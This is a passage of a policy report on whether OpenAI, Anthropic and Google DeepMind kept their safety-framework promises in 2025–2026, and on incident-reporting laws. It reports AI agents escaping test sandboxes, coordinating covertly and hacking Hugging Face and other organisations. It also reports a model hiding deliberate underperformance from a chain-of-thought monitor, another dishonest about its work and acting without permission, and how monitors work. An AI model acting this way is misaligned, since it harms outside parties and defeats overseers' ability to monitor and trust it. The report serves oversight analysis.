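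Under the first version, if a model set off an early warning before the safeguards were ready, Google would either put further deployment or development on hold or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. A company that is reluctant to stop can therefore choose the extra tests.

The later versions put more weight on a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before a model that has reached a critical level goes on general release. Version 3.0 extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. The review controls how Google uses an existing model, but it doesn't necessarily stop the company from training a more capable one.

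In the February 2025 version, Google also wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This escape clause is broader than OpenAI's, and Google does not have to announce that it is using it.

| Company and version | Trigger | Promised holding action | Who decides | Whom it will tell | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A model reaches the Critical level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | The public, when it releases a major model | It may lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker, but must announce this and stay more protective than the rival |
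| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A model can automate AI research, and either no rival is close or all such rivals have strong safeguards | Delay development and deployment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and trust in some cases | The board, the trust and the public, through Risk Reports | The duty to delay ends if Anthropic loses its lead, and never applies if a close rival is careless |
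| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Withhold general release until the safety case is accepted | Internal governance bodies | It aims to tell governments about serious risks that it has not reduced | The previous version made adoption partly dependent on other companies |

### Can a promise bind a company that can edit it?

The companies have some good reasons to revise their frameworks. Tests go out of date, and a threshold that seemed alarming in 2023 may turn out to matter little. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company was improving its models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Some revisions have also made the rules stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer.

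Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause was about competition, not better evidence. It said that if a careful company stops while others continue, it can no longer do safety research on the best models, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed a similar concern.

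The argument has some force, since a pause by one company might reduce the total danger very little. But Anthropic could foresee having to pause while its rivals carried on. METR suggested an escape clause for that situation in 2023, the same year that Anthropic made its promise. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. By the test used so far, removing the promise looks like rewriting it before the company had to keep it.

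*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. That is a fair defence of how Anthropic treats its current models, but the promise to pause was about future models whose safeguards might not be ready.

Critics took the change as evidence about the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Their doubts have some basis, because the companies largely control the text. At OpenAI, the leadership that the framework is supposed to restrain also approves changes to it. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the trust, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. California now requires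 large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers still choose most of the contents.

Still, a promise can have some effect even if the company that made it can change it. Anthropic had to drop its pledge in public and got a lot of bad press for it. A company that expects this may keep an inconvenient rule a little longer, or start building safeguards sooner so that the rule is easier to keep.

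Both companies had also warned readers that the texts would change. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" in 2023 and again in 2025, and Anthropic says it always intended its policy to be one too. But some of Anthropic's staff apparently described the policy as much firmer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, one critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He said they had also told him to hold Anthropic to it.

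## What did AI companies do when a threshold was reached?

Anthropic was the first company to report that a model had reached a threshold requiring stricter safeguards. It did so in May 2025, more than a year and a half after the first framework appeared, though it was not sure that the model had reached the threshold.

### The precautions of 2025

Anthropic tested whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. In one trial, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed its threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed it.

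Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to act as though a model was above a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. It could not show this for Opus 4, so when it released the model on 22 May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It added classifiers, smaller models that read questions and answers as they appear and block help with such weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security measures, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights and limiting how fast data could leave the servers that held them.

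The safeguards were a modest burden. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions about biology, but Anthropic had been preparing them for months and launched without any visible delay. It kept its promise to guard against misuse, but its promise on security belongs under "rewritten first" because it had narrowed that standard eight days earlier.

In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI described the extra safeguards and testing it was preparing. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the system as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

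Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a High model but has no clear rule for a model that might be High, so OpenAI was more careful than it had promised to be. By the standard used here, the promise was never tested, because nobody had confirmed that the model was High and OpenAI released the product anyway. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company was still treating its best model as High in biology only as a precaution 14 months later. The model had passed the warning level on three of four tests, but OpenAI was thinking of retiring two of those because they had become too easy.

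### A disputed rating in February 2026

OpenAI gave its first High rating for cyberattacks to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of launching the model without all the safeguards the framework required.

The dispute was about protections against the model itself. Under the framework, a High rating can require OpenAI to guard against a model that deceives or works against its developers during heavy internal use. OpenAI replied that this duty applies only when a model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026).

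On OpenAI's reading of its own rule, the duty never applied, so the company broke the rule only if the Midas Project's reading was correct. Outsiders could not settle which reading was right, because OpenAI had written the rule and also judged how autonomous the model was. The company's defence became harder to use in July, when two of its newer models worked unsupervised for days while breaking into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

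### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not offer the model to the general public. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic had also tested how well its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

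Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. About a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to look for flaws in their own products. So could more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It wanted these organisations to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had a similar tool.

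No written rule required any of this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and the company said in the model's system card (the safety report it publishes with a new model) that the decision did not stem from the policy. The policy's promises therefore count as "never tested", even though Anthropic gave up more than it had in 2025 by forgoing general sales of its best model. The decision also brought it a lot of publicity. Some commentators suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview to everyone anyway, in which case it gave up less than it seemed to.

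Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without authorisation since the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had guessed where to find the model online. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had reached its own systems. The group apparently wanted to play with the model, not attack anyone. But a restricted release to dozens of organisations depends on the security of every partner and contractor, just as the Meltdown embargo had depended on thousands of people keeping the secret.

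The head start over rivals was short as well. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying customers on 23 April. A week later the AI Security Institute reported that the model had completed its 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. The institute's testers did not face GPT-5.5's full safeguards, so ordinary users could not do the same as easily. Still, Anthropic's decision had kept this level of ability from the market for about two weeks.

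Anthropic had said it hoped to release Mythos-class models once it had better safeguards, but it set no test for those safeguards in advance. In June it released a version of Mythos that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes as safer. An Anthropic executive told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Anthropic made a new judgement when it held Mythos Preview back in April, and another when it relaxed that restraint in June. Its policy had missed the danger, which supports the objection that a list of thresholds drawn up in advance can miss the danger that actually arises. The company acted anyway, but a rival or a customer could not have known beforehand that it would. If it had chosen to sell the model in April, nobody could have accused it of breaking its policy.

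### Had OpenAI already crossed the line in July?

OpenAI's framework included a threshold for cyberattacks and an instruction to halt development at its highest level. The first argument over whether that instruction applied took place before anyone outside the company had heard of Astra.

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased system. Nolan asked several specialists whether the models had met the Critical definition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought it "looks awfully like" the unreleased model had. Johnson agreed on a plain reading, but said OpenAI could disagree. One route to Critical requires working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the models might not have shown the most serious kind, such as taking control of the core of an operating system.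 Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. On 7 August it said that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High. It did not separately mention the unreleased system. The critics have a reasonable case, since the second route to Critical requires only a new kind of attack on a well-defended ("hardened") target, and Hugging Face was a real company with defences. But nobody has shown that Hugging Face counted as hardened, and the framework does not define the word. If Hugging Face did count, the duty to halt began in July, and everything OpenAI did about Astra came several weeks late.

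### Astra, from notice to release

OpenAI's staff concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and the company published a notice the next day. It had run the relevant tests only over the previous few days, so its response was very fast compared with the earlier cases.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found or decided | What happened to the work |
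|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Its research systems need much stronger security | It stops models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then lets some work resume. It pauses some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | It pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules. Other Astra work continues |
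| 18 August | It needs stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training | Its largest planned training run is on hold and many Astra jobs remain paused. Some Astra training and testing continues |
| 28 August | The new requirements for the large run are in place | It restarts the run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are good enough for release | It still holds back some smaller experimental runs |
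| 3 September | Astra is ready for customers | It releases Astra to a limited set of organisations, with all paying ChatGPT users to follow within days |

According to Axios, a White House official said OpenAI had also "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

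OpenAI's most demanding new internal rule required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools from 7 August. The company had set up the monitoring system after the July break-in, at first only for training and tests in which a model could use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine what the model did and how it reasoned. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

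OpenAI said these measures were a heavy burden and delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. The delay to Astra is harder to measure, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. Less than four weeks passed between the notice and the launch. Even so, the model mattered a great deal to the company. At the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

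### How sure was the Critical rating?

OpenAI's strongest evidence came from tests on real software. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which it did in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

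Other results were less clear. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, partly because it remembered old flaws from its training. On a new version built from flaws disclosed since June, it scored 39%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra could solve 86 of its 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category.

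OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though it could have used Irregular's finding to argue against that rating, since both routes to Critical involve hardened systems. This is the most encouraging part of the episode, because elsewhere people with a motive to doubt the evidence have often delayed responses. But by then the rating no longer prevented a launch. OpenAI announced it in the same post in which it said the safeguards were sufficient for release.

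### Did OpenAI halt?

The best argument that OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" is that the promise applies only once a model has reached the Critical level, and only until OpenAI has specified a standard for Critical safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI knew only that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, so on a strict reading it started holding back work more than three weeks before it had to. By 18 August it had defined much stricter requirements for isolating its systems, restricting access to the internet and monitoring the model, so the standard already existed when it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It allowed Astra work that met the requirements and stopped the rest. On this view, "halt" means that nobody may develop a Critical model under inadequate rules, and by OpenAI's account nobody did.

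Most journalists assumed that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at this threshold. Fortune (2026) wrote this on 18 August, and added that OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time.

The stronger case is that OpenAI kept the promise only in part. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI gave priority to safety work when it moved paused jobs to the new systems, but it has not said that the training that continued was only for safety. Most readers would expect "halt further development" to mean a full stop, like the one in OpenAI's 2023 example.

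On 7 August OpenAI was still putting its stricter controls in place, and on 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" the requirements. If doubt was enough to trigger the instruction, as OpenAI's own response suggests, the company should have stopped development until the standard was ready. Instead, it continued some of the work while writing the standard.

The two-week training pause was the closest thing to a real halt and got most of the headlines, but it is weak evidence of how companies respond when a threshold is reached. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it wrote that it had paused this training after the incident to secure its systems. It has not given the dates of the pause, which may have been largely over when the Astra results came in. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a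 member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference in the week of the notice that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the incident had begun a broader change in how the AI companies thought about scaling safely.

The large run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, not the version it was about to sell. Waiting was a real sacrifice, but it was brief. OpenAI later said an internal model in training since 28 August was already performing better than anything before it, including in mathematics. If this was the same run, the hold set the company back a few weeks at most.

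The fairest verdict is therefore "kept in part". OpenAI publicly declared the trigger before it was certain the threshold had been reached, and accepted delays and expense that it could have made a case for avoiding, but it kept developing the model. The written rule seems to have led to some measures that the shock of July alone would not have, mainly the public notice, the wider monitoring and the stricter treatment of all Astra work. It is less clear that the rule stopped any training.

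Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, but neither was stopping. Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

### Were the safeguards good enough for release?

OpenAI's second duty was to release a Critical model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company identified two dangers. A criminal might use Astra to attack somebody, or Astra might attack somebody without being asked.

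OpenAI restricted what the public version would do to limit its use by criminals. It helps ordinary users review and repair code but refuses to write working attacks. In tests, it completed 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration attack. The figure was 92% for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue, who need such attacks to check which flaws are dangerous. OpenAI opened the programme to a small group first. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Four outside firms found no serious way around the full set of safeguards.

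These restrictions also hinder defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had to use an open Chinese model to deal with the July attack because Anthropic's models refused to help.

Outside critics concentrated on the second danger. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the launch irresponsible because OpenAI was relying on evidence of good behaviour that it knew to be weak. OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading their chain of thought, the notes a model writes while it works on a problem. OpenAI says Astra's notes are harder to monitor than Sol's. The AI Security Institute found that, without writing any notes, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a skilled person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide the fact, a monitor reading its notes caught it less than 11% of the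 time on one set of questions, whereas the monitor had caught Sol nearly every time.

OpenAI's main evidence that Astra would behave better than Sol came from a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave each model a very hard task and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. Sol tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had helped investigate the incident, thought a fall from a high rate to almost zero suggested that OpenAI had patched specific problems without fixing the drives behind them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that Astra so often recognised it was being tested that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra wrote malicious code and invented false identities to trick software developers into accepting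 it.

In OpenAI's favor, it published most of this evidence itself. When it instructed Astra to attack the tempting target, a monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its notes caught every successful attack. The AI Security Institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitoring, and had limited time. In the institute's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, so it might behave better outside a simulation, although other models have mistaken real systems for simulations.

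But the framework gives no number for "sufficiently", so almost any level of remaining risk could satisfy the promise, and no outsider can show that OpenAI broke it. OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards met the standard after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group. Two OpenAI researchers publicly said they were worried. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring models' reasoning, said the company had no good substitute for that monitoring.

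At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a new promise that the company would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a certain level", and would hold back scaling until it had regained confidence. Transformer noted that he did not say what that level was.

### A cancelled launch in September

OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model had been due to appear in ChatGPT in October. It was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse on safety. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not reliable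 enough to release.

The decision left the company without a finished product and caused it some embarrassment. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. In *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, Hale (2026) expected GPT-6.1 to be delayed. For customers, the decision did amount to roughly a delay, because OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

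It is unclear whether OpenAI was keeping a written promise. If GPT-6.1 was as good at hacking as Astra, which seems likely, the framework required adequate safeguards against unauthorised actions, and such safeguards are harder to provide for a model that ignores the limits of its task. But OpenAI told a reporter only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*. No published threshold covers dishonesty about completed work. The decision looks more like Anthropic's in April than like a company following a protocol. It is also the clearest case so far of an AI company giving up a launch because of its own test results.

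Google restricted access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in the same month. Google's rules require a safety case before general release, and restricting the release is one way to comply. Whether this counts as keeping a promise depends on whether Argon had reached a critical capability level and how much Google gave up by not selling it more widely.

### Models too dangerous to release

On November 24, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models. These models were far more capable than the public ones and had been difficult to control in internal tests. Some staff thought better safeguards would solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

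The doubts of anonymous employees don't show that either company has crossed a threshold and ignored it, but they do raise a problem for promises that apply mainly at release. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did so could use a dangerous model every day without breaking a rule about general release. OpenAI's rules for Critical models would still apply, because they cover development. Anthropic's promise to delay also covers development, but hacking ability does not trigger it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. With an internal model, outsiders would also have no launch, system card or missing product from which to learn that a threshold had been reached.

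## Whom must an AI company tell, and how soon were they told?

Until 2025, almost nothing required an AI company to tell outsiders what its unreleased models could do. California and the European Union now have reporting requirements in effect, New York's begin in January 2027, and Congress has several proposals.

### California's incident rule

The main American law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its incident-reporting rule applies to every developer of such a model, while most of its other rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

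A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
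- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. (A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.)
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

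The first three kinds of incident require somebody to have been harmed already. The legislature wrote in its introduction to the law that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but no clause requires a report when one emerges, even if it is dangerous.

Other parts of SB 53 do cover unreleased models, including the incident rule. A large developer's safety framework must also cover the risks of using its models internally, and the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

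The invented company's unreleased model got through 26 of the 30 steps to a power network's controls in September, but the company would have no incident to report. If it had sent its last summary in August, it could wait until November to tell the state, when the model would already have been on sale for several weeks.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Only the attorney general can sue over violations of the law, which include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of this size.

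A dispute over these duties began within the year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a new accusation by the Midas Project, the watchdog that had challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. The accusation is not a finding by a court or the state.

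### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) sets a shorter deadline. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

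New York's governor signed the final text of the state's law on 27 March 2026. It brings the law closer to California's and shares some of its key definitions, so discovering a capability probably won't count as an incident in New York either. The New York law did not apply to anything that happened in 2026.

The EU's AI Act has much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose them on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses such a risk. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level, or of learning that it will.

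This is the earliest notice that any of these laws requires, because it can fall due while the model is still in training. But its trigger is essentially the size of the training run, so the Commission learns that a very large model exists or is coming, while the company does not have to disclose a capability such as breaking into a power network.

Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code, which also calls for a report to the AI Office on each model's risks by about the time the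 model goes on the market.

The Act's main limit is that it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption could be hard to apply to cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on sale, and an unreleased model responsible for much of the activity. A lawyer could argue that the incident rule applied because of Sol, or that the whole incident was exempt as a test.

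| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who must hear | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from using a model internally | Every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
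| SB 53, release | A new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | The public | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, size | A model reaches the systemic-risk level, or will | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
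| EU AI Act, incidents | A serious incident | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (only a bill) | A serious incident or certain dangerous capabilities | Seven days | US Department of Commerce | $2 million |

### Will federal law replace the state rules?

The last row is the only one in which finding a capability would itself start the reporting deadline. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 25 June. According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), a developer would have to report a model that tries to get around its controls, gains unauthorised access or resists being shut down. The duty could also cover a model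 that shows potentially dangerous abilities in hacking or work with critical infrastructure. In the most serious cases, the Commerce Department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours of receiving the report. Under the bill, the invented company would have to notify the government about two weeks before its launch.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the state rules with one national standard for incident reports, audits and risk assessments. Two Republican congressmen proposed it on 23 July with some Democratic support (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

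President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge a state law, but it can't repeal one. Both states have also prepared for a federal rule. California can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can do the same.

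The pressure inside California has been to strengthen SB 53. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked the state to tighten the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law had not covered the incident, and Scott Wiener, who wrote it, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The closest of the law's four definitions is the one about deceiving a developer, but breaking out of a test environment isn't obviously deception. California does not appear to have changed the definitions since.

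### Voluntary channels

Governments learn about some unreleased models because companies let them run tests. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many models on a similar basis. These arrangements fill part of the gap in the laws, since a government that runs its own tests doesn't have to wait for the company to notify it. But they are voluntary, so a company can decline to submit a model.

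An outside tester can also be the first to see something go wrong. The British institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's safeguards off and internet access deliberately turned on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own account on 4 August, and Anthropic published its analysis in October.

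The White House added a demand in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on government websites. A new federal task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published the following week. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. It also provides channels for reporting near misses.

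This definition suits 2026 much better than California's because it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. But a control incident or near miss requires a model to do something, so a test result alone would not normally qualify. There also seems to be no statute behind the task force's use of "must".

### How long did the Hugging Face disclosure take?

The break-in at Hugging Face followed about two months of smaller breaches inside OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August. The company began training an experimental model on 7 May. Within days, agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another on an internal server. On 26 May they used the server to gain indirect internet access for the first time, and a month later they took control of the server.

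On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI cancelled the stolen credentials, deleted the messages, fixed the flaw and reported it. By then, more than five weeks had passed since the agents first reached the internet. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

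Later in July, agents in a separate set of hacking tests found another unknown flaw in the same software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's staff detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated. Willison adds that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had used. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because somebody had used them in an attack. Until that conversation, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible.

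The break-in happened after the outage of 4 July and was public by 22 July, when Willison first wrote about it, so it became public in less than three weeks. OpenAI followed with the conference talk and then, on 26 August, the technical report. It is less clear when officials first heard. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and later served a subpoena.

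OpenAI disclosed this quickly and in unusual detail by the standards of the outbreak and software cases. No rule clearly required the disclosure, so it doesn't count as keeping a promise. OpenAI also had less choice than it might seem, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and was likely to keep looking for the attacker. The events of May and June are a better test of what a company does when no one else can find out what happened. OpenAI apparently said nothing publicly about them until after the break-in.

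Openness may also have hurt OpenAI. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which sets out what failed and who knew about it, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to other developers. In November California sued OpenAI, claiming that poor safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Similarly, after South Africa reported the Omicron variant, other countries suspended flights from it. The comparison is limited because South Africa had not caused the variant, but another company's lawyers may still conclude that disclosure is risky.

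### Anthropic's disclosures and the Philadelphia police

Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face news. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The earliest incident was in April. Two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed anything, and the company was still trying to reach the third, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

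That search covered about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, but it missed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside review that had not yet properly begun. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

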